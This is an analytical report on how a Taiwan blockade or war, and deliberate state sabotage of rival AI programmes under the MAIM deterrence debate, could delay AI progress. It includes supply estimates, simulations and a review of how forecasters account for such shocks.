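Natural gas would probably be the first supply to run short. The news site Arab48 reported in July 2026 that Taiwan's reserves cover 12 days of consumption, compared with about three weeks in Japan and a month in South Korea. Gas generates more than 42% of Taiwan's electricity and coal about 39%. The government plans to expand gas storage to 24 days of consumption by 2027, but the tanks may not be full when a crisis starts.

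The reserves would last longer if Taiwan burned less gas or if some tankers still arrived:

days until the gas runs out = R ÷ (f − a)

R is the reserve in days of normal use, f is the share of normal use that continues, and a is the share of normal deliveries that still gets through.

In a quarantine that let in three-quarters of the usual gas, a 12-day reserve would last 48 days without rationing. If Taiwan cut its gas use by a quarter, imports would cover its use indefinitely. That would reduce its electricity supply by about 10%, and the government could probably limit the cuts to users other than the fabs. In a full blockade, halving gas use would make the 12-day reserve last 24 days, or 48 once the new storage was full.

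A single estimate of how many days Taiwan's energy would last can therefore mislead. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), part of a series that monitors the Taiwan Strait, sets out Taiwan's stockpile requirements and mix of power sources but deliberately omits a combined "days-of-energy figure." Its review of November 22 found no material change since early September.

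The fabs might keep running after the gas ran out, because coal and other sources supply about 58% of Taiwan's electricity and TSMC uses around 8%. If the government protected TSMC completely, everyone else would have a little over half the electricity they normally use. Taiwan could perhaps endure that for a while, but TSMC's local suppliers would need power too, and a grid without its gas plants would struggle to meet the evening peak. Taiwan also imports its coal, so the 58% would shrink as coal stocks ran down.

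Taiwan got through the gas shortage of 2026 without power cuts because it could afford spot prices about twice as high as before the Iran war. The United States became its largest gas supplier in April. Taiwan had $597.2 billion in foreign exchange reserves at the end of June, and that wealth would also help in a quarantine, when it might have to pay shipowners much more to take the risk. But Hormuz showed that few ships will sail through a strait after a navy has attacked some of them and laid mines.

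In October, Taiwan agreed to buy 6 million tons of gas a year from a planned project in Alaska. Tankers from Alaska could cross the Pacific without passing through other straits. Focus Taiwan's *Alaska LNG deal may boost Taiwan's energy resilience* (2026) gives 2031 or 2032 as the earliest date for deliveries. The tankers would still have to reach a Taiwanese port.

Taiwan's armed forces rehearsed that last step in 2026, when Han Kuang, their largest annual exercise, gave a central role to a quarantine and blockade for the first time. In one scenario, China had closed the west coast ports, and supplies had to arrive by a "strategic lifeline" off the east coast. According to RTP, a minesweeper cleared a route, warships and coast guard vessels escorted a landing ship standing in for a freighter, and civilian trucks carried the supplies inland. This might work for food, ammunition and drums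 of chemicals. Liquefied gas needs a special terminal, so opening an eastern port to freighters would not by itself keep the power stations running.

### Chips that cannot leave

A full blockade would affect AI developers before it affected the fabs. Finished chips are light and valuable enough to export by air, so a quarantine limited to shipping would hardly affect chip exports at first. A blockade that also closed the airports would stop those exports on the first day, regardless of how much natural gas Taiwan had left.

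How long the shortage continued after a blockade ended would depend on the state of the fabs. If they had kept running throughout a one-month blockade, a month's worth of finished chips would be ready for the first flights out, and customers would get them a month late. If the fabs had lost power and all their unfinished wafers, they would have to start again with blank ones, and the gap in deliveries would last four to six months.

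Even the longer gap need not cause a lasting setback for AI. If installed compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and output returned to its old path after six months, installed compute would be about two months behind a year later. A short blockade would therefore affect AI progress much as a very bad earthquake would, if it did no physical damage and companies resumed building new fabs.

A longer blockade would exhaust other supplies, including liquid helium, which doesn't keep for long. *After Israel and Ukraine, Taiwan business leaders fear Taipei-Beijing tensions* (Hunter, 2023) reports that TSMC depends on constant contact with companies in Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and engineering software. Chipmakers don't publish how much of each item they keep, so outsiders can't tell which would run out first. With strict rationing, some advanced production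 might continue for a month or two. A fab could also keep making wafers until an essential machine failed and no spare part was available.

A blockade would affect plants elsewhere too, because most of the AI chips from Arizona could no longer reach Taiwan for packaging.

### Could China run a captured fab?

In an invasion, fighting would probably halt production within days, even if no missile hit a fab. China would then have to restart the plants under occupation. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force," because an attack would cut the plants off from their foreign suppliers and leave them "non-operable." Liu had a reason to say this, since he wanted to discourage an attack, but Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, agrees that keeping the fabs running without imported parts and maintenance would be extraordinarily difficult.

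A shortage of skilled workers could be harder to overcome than a shortage of parts. Teams from ASML and other equipment makers work beside TSMC's engineers. In a 2022 ChinaTalk interview, *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that ASML would keep sending staff after an invasion. He also thought China would need the willing cooperation of Taiwan's engineers, and that much of the industry's value would disappear without it. In a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason note that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to manage them.

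Taiwan or its allies might also disable the fabs on purpose. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's journal proposed destroying TSMC's plants so that an invasion would gain China nothing. A reply in the next issue objected that the United States would be offering to blow up the industry that makes its partner economically important.

Yadav and Reason doubt that a threat to demolish the fabs would deter China, because China cares about Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Carrying out the threat could also damage Taiwanese morale and weaken the case for American help. They find it more plausible that Taiwan would disable a few essential machines. The timing would be difficult. Disabling the machines early would cripple Taiwan's main industry even if Taiwan won, but waiting could give Chinese troops time to intervene. Engineers inside the plants might decide for themselves,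 whatever the government wanted. Chen Ming-tong, a former head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, seemed to hint at such a plan when he said that a captured "golden hen" would lay no golden eggs.

Evacuating key staff would have a similar effect without damaging any machines. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, so Taiwan would have to choose a small group with irreplaceable knowledge and hold out long enough to get them to Japan or South Korea. Yadav and Reason consider this unlikely.

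*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives two other ways a captured fab could stop working: accidental destruction during the fighting, and Chinese sabotage if foreign forces tried to retake the island. It also considers a peaceful takeover in which the fabs keep working. China might then redirect their chips to its own market, or companies might stop investing in new plants because the future was too uncertain. Redirected output would be almost as bad for an American AI developer as a destroyed fab.

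The case against a restart is strong in the short term but weaker over several years. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions on China to weaken, as they did with Russia, so some foreign supplies might return. Chinese engineers could learn to operate the machines for older processes, and some Taiwanese staff might keep working because they would need their jobs. Making the newest accelerators would be much harder, because China would need EUV parts from ASML, and export controls already keep ASML from selling its most advanced machines there.

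### Twenty months or fifteen years?

Estimates of how long the world would take to recover from losing Taiwan's chip industry range from under two years to two decades. They differ mostly because they are based on different definitions of recovery.

| Estimate | What has to recover | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 months | Other companies' technology, to TSMC's level | Not stated |
| More than "several years" | Supply of the chips that Taiwan makes | New plants continue to open elsewhere |
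| 4 to 5 years | Output of AI accelerators, to its level before the war | Packaging capacity outside Taiwan grows 80% a year |
| At least 10 years | Manufacturing skill | Taiwan's engineers are unavailable |
| About 15 years | World chip production | The whole Taiwanese industry and its know-how are gone |
| At least 20 years | US independence from Taiwan and China | The United States makes what it now buys from both |

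*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post about how a war might affect AI, cites the shortest estimate, twenty months, from another report without giving the reasoning behind it. That is less than the usual interval between two generations of chips, so Samsung or Intel could plausibly match TSMC's best process in that time. But Samsung could match the process and still lack the fabs to replace TSMC's volume.

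The 15-year estimate appears in ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview with Breckenfeld and Hassan Khan, who has a doctorate in engineering and public policy. It assumes that a war or embargo destroys Taiwan's entire chip industry, including companies that supply specialized materials to fabs in other countries. Replacing that industry would cost trillions of dollars and require the world to relearn the engineering. In the meantime, production would fall to the level of the early 2000s.

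A fall that deep is hard to reconcile with Taiwan's share of the industry. Hunter puts that share at 30% of worldwide chip sales of $574 billion. The other 70%, about $400 billion, is far more than the whole industry sold in any year of the early 2000s. World production could drop to early-2000s levels only if most of the surviving fabs also stopped because they lacked Taiwanese supplies. Some would stop, but they would have strong reasons to find substitutes, and 15 years is a long time to do so.

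Breckenfeld's own estimates in the interview are shorter. He says building new fabs would take "a few years, at least" and calls that optimistic. He thinks other countries would be at least a decade behind if the engineers were lost too. Khan expected some foreign specialists to leave Taiwan for plants in other countries, where their skills would speed up the recovery. TSMC has since trained staff in Arizona and begun volume production there, so a complete loss of its know-how is less likely than it was in 2022.

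The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* takes a middle position, predicting that new plants abroad will soften a disruption but calling it "nearly impossible" to replace Taiwan's chips even over several years. The 20-year figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan to up defense spending and develop Iron Dome inspired missile protection*, is for full American independence from both Taiwan and China. AI developers don't need that, since they could also buy chips from South Korea or Japan.

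For AI, the estimate of four to five years is the most relevant, and it still understates the setback because it measures a return to the old level of output. The growth path behind that estimate starts at 10% of the former supply, so the first four years add up to:

10% + 18% + 32% + 58% = 118% of one year's former output

In four years, the world would add only slightly more AI compute than it used to add in one. Installed compute would roughly double, whereas growth of 2.5-fold a year would have raised it 39-fold. Without the war, the world would have reached that level in about 10 months, so it would be more than three years behind. The calculation ignores chips wearing out, which would lower the total, and improvements in chip design, which would raise it.

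AI capability would probably fall behind by less, because developers would still find better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and AI gives researchers moderate help, capability would be about 28 months behind after those four years. The delay would be about 17 months if algorithms kept improving at their usual rate and about 44 months if they stopped improving. All three figures assume the war doesn't damage data centers or scatter research teams.

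### The cost to the economy

Hunter cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that a blockade alone would cost the world economy $2 trillion. Walters's *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy* cites a study that found a major disruption of Taiwan's chip industry could affect as much as $1.6 trillion of US economic activity a year, or about 8% of US GDP. Tom's Hardware cites a researcher's estimate that a strike on Hsinchu would reduce world GDP by 6% to 10%.

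These figures don't all measure the same thing. The $1.6 trillion is activity that a disruption could "affect," and not all of it would be lost. If a carmaker can't finish a $40,000 car because it lacks a few dollars' worth of chips, this kind of estimate can include the car's full price. That is reasonable for a short stoppage, because the carmaker loses the sale. Over time, companies would redesign products and give scarce chips to the most valuable uses, so the loss should be smaller than the amount at risk.

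The loss can also be estimated from the chip shortage during the pandemic. ChinaTalk cites a Goldman Sachs report that this 20% shortage affected 169 industries and would take 0.5 to 1 percentage point off GDP growth. If losses rose in proportion, losing Taiwan's 30% share would cost 0.75% to 1.5% of GDP, less than a fifth of the 8% in Walters's article. ChinaTalk warns against this calculation because damage grows faster than the shortage once companies run out of stock. American companies held only five days of chip inventory during the pandemic shortage. The true loss is probably between the two estimates, but closer to 8% in the first year.

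A recession would also hurt AI developers, who would already have few new chips to buy. Investors who had lost money elsewhere might be less willing to pay for data centers or for the power plants needed later. But the chips in existing data centers would become much more valuable, and companies that owned them could charge more for their use.

### Would the United States or China lose more?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes a national security policy for advanced AI, argues that an invasion would hurt the West's AI development much more than China's. Western companies get nearly all their advanced AI chips from Taiwan, while China spends heavily every year on its own chip industry. An invasion could therefore give China the advantage in chips that the United States has now.

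*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* expresses less certainty. China also gets many of its AI chips from Taiwan, directly or through American companies such as Nvidia. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down harder on smuggling. The United States would still have TSMC's Arizona fab and Intel's plants. Chinese fabs would be hard to stop without bombing them, but they are less advanced. Yadav and Reason estimated that training an AI system on chips from older processes might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much.

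The United States also starts with far more installed compute. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so even if China had owned all the rest, they would have had 2.4 times as much. If American compute stopped growing, the time that China would need to catch up is:

years to catch up = ln L ÷ ln k

L is the size of the American lead and k is the factor by which China's compute grows each year from its own production.

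| Annual growth of China's compute | Lead of 2.4 to 1 | Lead of 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 2-fold | 1.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 5-fold | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |

The lead of 9 to 1 comes from *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, an amateur simulation that takes its starting figures from the scenario *AI 2027*. It compares one leading American developer with one leading Chinese developer. It assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American companies by a factor of 12 to 18, and that the Chinese developer's compute grows fivefold a year. In the version where compute matters most, an invasion in November 2026 leads to the two developers having done about the same amount of work by late 2028.

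That result follows almost entirely from the fivefold growth. China's compute has grown partly through imported chips, which a war would cut off, and its fabs need foreign machines and parts. China's compute seems unlikely to grow that fast from domestic production alone soon after a war. If it grew more slowly, the American lead would last several years, and new plants in Arizona would extend it. The United States would probably lose more new chips than China at first but still have more compute in total. Whether it kept that lead would depend on which country expanded production faster.

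*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes similar results from a strategy game in which teams act as governments and AI companies. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted toward Taiwan mainly because of compute, and its actions led to the seizure of TSMC's fabs. The seizure set Western companies back significantly. China sometimes gained, but only if it resumed production. The games are better evidence of how the players think than of what governments would do.

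A negotiated end to a blockade could help China more than a war would. The forum post suggests that the United States might loosen export controls, or let China use technology from TSMC or ASML, in return for peace. China would then have access to working fabs and willing suppliers, which it could hardly get by force. The RAND Corporation ran an exercise on the choices leaders would face, and *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) concluded that they would generally have no good short-term responses if China moved to take Taiwan.

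### How likely is a war or a blockade?

US officials now consider an invasion before 2028 "increasingly unlikely," according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), an October 1 Reuters report based on unnamed sources. In March, US intelligence agencies stated in their annual assessment that China did not then plan to invade in 2027 and would prefer to gain control of Taiwan without force. American governments had worried about 2027 for years because they believed President Xi Jinping had ordered his military to be ready by then. China has never confirmed that order, and being ready would not mean it had decided to attack.

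The officials gave two main reasons. Anti-corruption purges have delayed the military's preparations and left Xi and only one other active member on a commission that used to have seven. China also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election, since a new government might be friendlier. If President Lai Ching-te's party wins again, the risk could rise, and one official expected 2028 to be turbulent.

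Taiwan's defense ministry still rates China's ability to land a large army on the island as "insufficient." Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against being too reassured by such judgments. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, developed equipment for landing troops without a port, and rapidly built up its missile forces. The Pentagon's December 2025 report called China's military buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*).

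None of these assessments gives a percentage. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* reported that, before the October report, the prediction market Manifold had put the probability of an invasion at around 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. If no invasion happened by the end of 2027, those figures implied a 19% chance of one in 2028 or 2029, or about 10% a year. The post's author thought 22% was a bit high and had bet against it. The officials' view is also a reason to lower the 2027 figure, but less of a reason to lower the figure for 2028 and 2029.

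The wording of survey questions matters because using force against Taiwan can mean much less than invading it. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) reviewed forecasts made between 2013 and 2023. A significant share of experts thought China would probably use some kind of force against Taiwan within ten years, but forecasters rated the overall risk of war as low.

TSMC's share price is another clue to the chance of an invasion, but it is hard to interpret. In 2023, investors paid about 13 times the company's annual earnings. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that, if an invasion would make the shares worthless, this price could reflect a 50% chance of one, provided the shares would otherwise be worth 26 times earnings. But if they would otherwise be worth only 15 times earnings, the same price would imply a chance of about 13%. Nobody can observe what the shares would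 be worth without the risk of invasion, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from the share price alone.

Most of these probabilities are for an invasion, so they understate the risk to chip supply. A quarantine or blockade could also disrupt supply without a landing, and China could end one without admitting defeat. The forum post reports higher market odds for a more limited conflict than for an invasion, but that could mean the seizure of a small island, which would not affect chip supply.

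Progress in AI could itself change the odds of an attack on Taiwan. China claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed, and a war could easily start over an election or a declaration of independence. But Stratechery's Ben Thompson argues that if the United States alone had AI that gave it an overwhelming military advantage, China's best strategy might be to destroy TSMC. He therefore wants China to remain dependent on TSMC's chips, so that attacking would hurt it. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* describes analyst Claus Aasholm's theory of another possible motive, that China would become the world's largest chipmaker if a war knocked out both Taiwan's and South Korea's fabs. Vision of Humanity counters that China would lose its own access to advanced chips, which its fabs can't yet replace. That loss would deter China less as its fabs improved,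 and China could destroy TSMC's plants with missiles, without the landing ships an invasion requires.

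## Deliberate attacks on a rival's AI programme

A government might deliberately attack a rival's AI programme because it feared what the rival was about to build. In a war over Taiwan, by contrast, the damage to AI would be a side effect of a territorial dispute. No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme for this reason, so the evidence consists of arguments about what leaders would do and simulations of how much delay an attack would cause.

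### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that rivals will sabotage any state that tries to reach superintelligence alone. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and might end with military strikes on data centers. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war.

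Their argument is that a state with the only superhuman AI scientists might quickly invent weapons that its rivals couldn't match, or even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. The rivals couldn't rely on its promise not to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. Sabotage might look safer to them than waiting. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short public version of the argument, China is ahead in AI and the United States threatens cyberattacks to stop it.

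The proposal predicts that states will sabotage a rival that gets close to superintelligence. It recommends that they make the threat explicit and predictable, so that nobody races and everyone has a reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the aim as holding off a dangerous race for some years, until governments can agree on a more stable system with inspections.

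On this view, Taiwan is the West's weak point. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware "for months or years if they desired." A blockade or a war could plausibly do this. Smaller incidents, such as the 2018 virus at TSMC, have interrupted supply much less.

### What would trigger an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but AI improves in small steps, so a country could keep enlarging its training runs without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act.

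Defenders of the strategy name a trigger for sabotage, an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems begins designing the next generation of AI without human researchers. They would treat this as a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that such a process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years.

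They also deny that a deterrent needs an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat. This comparison helps their case less than it seems to, because a power grid failure is obvious to everyone, whereas the automation of research increases gradually inside a company. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

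### Can a rival see how far a program has got?

To act in time, a government would need to know how close its rival was. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites two occasions when Americans misjudged a competitor: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 and the release of surprisingly cheap AI systems by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nuclear tests were easier to detect. After the Soviet Union secretly exploded a nuclear device in Kazakhstan, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles.

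Large data centres are easy to see, but a government can't tell from their size what the AI inside can do. Even the developers' own tests measure this imprecisely. Poor information could lead a government to attack a harmless project or to miss a dangerous one.

The strategy's supporters expect espionage to fill much of this gap, and they want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand more openness. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* suggests that an AI system could inspect a rival's code and report only whether the code complied with an agreement. Such inspections would answer the objection if they worked, but governments would first have to develop the technology and then trust it. Until then, the threat would depend on the same kind of intelligence gathering that failed to predict Sputnik.

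### Retaliation

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would take an enormous risk by attacking the other's data centers. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly.

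*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to compare the two kinds of standoff. In the nuclear case, a first strike makes sense only if the value of winning exceeds:

V* = [I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of acting. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, attacking is rational when winning is worth more than about 12. If the chance is 10%, winning has to be worth more than 910. Missiles that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking irrational by lowering π, and more destructive weapons strengthen the effect by raising D.

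The AI race in this model has no such safeguard. If the leader builds an AI it can control, it completely dominates the other side, which can't retaliate. If the leader loses control, both sides suffer the full disaster. Holding back protects neither side, so the danger alone doesn't stop the race.

A credible threat of sabotage would add the missing penalty for racing. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this threat doesn't depend on retaliation, since states would disrupt a project before it succeeded. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States, and it might be able to steal the most advanced systems. If the gap stayed small, neither side would have much reason to attack.

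A determined state might also ignore the threat of sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that halting a programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the country would have to spend money on protection instead of research and would reveal its intentions. This is a fair point, but it supports only the weaker claim that sabotage would slow the race without preventing it.

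### Putting a number on it

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

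0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Delaney presents the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more, but his definitions imply 42%. His second step already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of one is 0.7 × 0.6. The 25% is better read as the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then backs down.

All three inputs are personal judgments, and multiplying them treats the steps as more independent than they are. China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back. The 60% for the second step also combines China's willingness to attack with the attack's effectiveness, both of which are uncertain. Cyberattacks are the most likely form of sabotage, but they may not cause six months of delay.

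### Simulated attacks on compute

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect sabotage to slow AI but not to stop it permanently, because better algorithms and better chips don't depend on a few large data centers. A simulation from 2026 tries to measure the delay. It covers the United States and China and combines three inputs:

- a forecast of the world's AI compute
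- estimates of each country's share and how it is spread among data centers, with China's share falling from about 14% to 9% by the time of the attack
- the AI Futures Model's account of how compute speeds up the search for better algorithms.

The delay is the extra time the country under attack needs to reach a target level of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.

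| What the attack removes | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of installed compute, once | Little delay |
| Most new chips, for years | Peak delay nearly ten times as large, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both | Similar peak, but later attacks still cause delay |
| Both, plus 90% of any new compute every month | Much longer delay |

Destroying 90% of a country's AI chips sounds decisive, but if factories elsewhere keep producing, new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. The formula for a halt in production needs only a small change to show this. If an attack destroys a share d of installed compute, which normally grows by a factor of g each year, then s years later:

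months behind = 12 × ln[g^s ÷ (g^s − d)] ÷ ln g

With growth of 2.5-fold a year, the results are:

| Share destroyed | Months behind at once | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 30 | 5.8 | 2.0 |

These figures measure compute rather than capability, and like the simulation, they assume that companies go on building data centers as planned. The simulation's author admits that private investors might refuse to pay for buildings that could be bombed, in which case the government would have to pay. But developers kept building in the Gulf after the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers.

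Halting chip production does more harm because most of the compute a fast-growing programme will need doesn't exist yet. The effect shrinks as the programme nears its goal, because more of the chips it needs are already installed. In the AI Futures Model, a late freeze on compute also does far less harm than an early one, but this is not independent confirmation because the simulation uses the same model of software progress.

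Any government that wants to use the threat faces a timing problem. An attack on chip production would cause the longest delay early on, when there is little proof that the rival's AI will be dangerous. By the time the proof exists, the rival has most of the chips it needs. In the last year before superintelligence, none of the simulated attacks caused a delay of more than three years, even those involving dozens of sites.

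China would be in an especially weak position. It would need to destroy more compute than the United States would, and would have less ability to strike at a distance. An attack on chip production would also reduce its own supply of Nvidia chips. Delaney suggests that Russia has a stronger motive, because it can't compete in AI by other means.

### Pooling what is left

A country under attack could take AI chips from other users and give them to its leading developer. In the simulation, the government gives the developer 90% of all surviving compute and 90% of any built later, and the developer uses all of it for AI research. This nearly cancels the delay from a combined attack on data centers and chip production.

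A simple example shows why pooling is so powerful. Suppose the leading developer has a fifth of its country's AI compute and spends 63% of that on research, with the rest serving customers. Its research then uses 12.6% of the national total. If an attack destroyed 86% of the country's compute and the government pooled 90% of the remainder, the developer would have:

0.9 × 14% = 12.6%

The leading American project could continue its research with as much compute as before, and after a milder attack it would have more. The simulation's author warns that a blockade of Taiwan could frighten the US government into pooling compute, leaving the project better off than if China had done nothing.

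In practice, pooling would probably recover less than this. The surviving chips would be of different types and in different places, which would make them harder to use for a single large training run. Businesses would lose AI services they relied on, and their owners might go to court. If the government had already pooled its compute because of the race, it would have no such reserve when the attack came.

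### How much depends on the assumptions

The simulation's author describes the results as a "ballpark 1-5 year delay." One of the two assumptions keeping the estimate that low is that the country under attack is determined to continue and will pay whatever that takes. If its leaders took the attack as a reason to negotiate, the delay could last as long as any resulting agreement. Supporters of deterrence are counting on that response, but a simulation of compute can't show how likely it is.

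The other assumption is that algorithms keep improving quickly with few new chips, because AI does more and more of the research. If progress depends more on compute, the results change unevenly:

- A single attack on data centers would still cause only a short delay, because installed compute would return almost to its normal path within two years.
- A long halt in chip production would do much more harm. For the loss of Taiwan's plants, the estimated delay more than doubles if algorithms stop improving.
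- Pooling would also become more valuable, since each chip it added to the leading project would make more difference.

The three-year limit for late attacks is the least secure result. If a permanent tenfold cut in R&D compute slowed progress about sixfold, as the modified AI Futures Model suggests, one remaining year of work would become six, a delay of five years (two and a half to seven across the model's range). This estimate leaves out pooling and new chips, both of which would shorten the delay, so it doesn't contradict the three-year limit. But an attacker who could keep compute low for a long time might gain considerably more than three years.

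Even a three-year delay might not help the attacker much. An attack would probably drive the rival's programme into secret, protected sites under military control, where safety might get less attention. That would work against a government that attacked to gain time for safety research. The attack would also give the rival a strong reason to dominate the attacker, which is a problem if the attacker acted out of fear of domination.

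Hendrycks and Khoja want only some years of restraint, so a delay of one to five years would fit their plan if governments used the time to reach an agreement. The simulation's author doubts that threats of military strikes could maintain a standoff for decades and suggests studying milder pressure, such as cyberattacks and economic sanctions. Nobody has yet estimated how long these measures would delay progress.

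## How forecasters have counted supply shocks

To include a shock in a forecast of AI progress, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is and how long it would delay progress. Forecasters have handled shocks in very different ways. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied their forecast by the chance that no war or other disaster would interfere. *AI 2027* used judgment to move its forecast dates later. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has deliberately left shocks out and forecasts how fast AI could advance if only technical limits held it back.

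### Multiplying in a chance of derailment

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered the paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* in a contest held by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that can quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks and do them at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AI that is equally capable but too expensive to use widely. They list ten conditions for it and estimate the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones hold.

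| Condition | Chance by 2043 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns tasks faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
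| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The risks of war, pandemics and depressions together reduce the forecast to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%, of what it would otherwise be. Without them, the result for 2043 would be 0.7% instead of 0.4%. The forecast is low mainly because the probabilities of the first five conditions multiply to about 1%.

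The figure for war combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a chance of about 75% that such a war would push transformative AGI past the deadline:

0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, which leaves 70%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from other people's forecasts to reach their 40%. In 2021, six superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the risk stays constant, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.86³, or about 36%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward slightly lower numbers, then raised their estimate because they expected progress toward AGI to make war more likely. The superforecasters' five years ended in July 2026 without such a conflict. This is only weak evidence against their forecast, since they had put the chance of no such conflict at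 about six in seven.

The forecasters attribute most of the danger to the loss of Taiwan's fabs, but a war could also slow AI progress in other ways. Governments might draft engineers or take over computing capacity for military use. An attack on London or the San Francisco Bay Area could kill or displace thousands of AI researchers.

For pandemics, they used a 1% annual chance of an outbreak as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over 20 years. They expected most such outbreaks to end or come under control without delaying AGI past 2043, so they put the chance of that delay at only 5% for natural pandemics and another 5% for engineered ones. They gave depressions a 10% chance and assumed that half would cause a long enough delay.

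The ten conditions don't include earthquakes, storms or factory accidents. Leaving them out probably makes little difference to a forecast for 2043, because the events described earlier stopped production for months at most, and only a delay of years would change the forecast much.

The last column of the table shows how much "derailment" depends on the deadline. The chance that war derails AGI falls from 30% for a 2043 deadline to 10% for a 2100 deadline, even though the longer period gives wars more time to break out. A ten-year interruption in the 2030s could easily prevent AGI from arriving by 2043, but the world would have made up the delay long before 2100.

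### Objections to the derailment figures

One critic thought the paper had confused the order of events, because its first five conditions already amount to transformative AGI. The critic argued that if the world had only a 1% chance of meeting them by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving little time for a war to derail it. The authors replied that the derailments would come earlier. They had meant to estimate the chance of transformative AGI if nothing derailed it, and then the chance of a derailment in a world otherwise on course.

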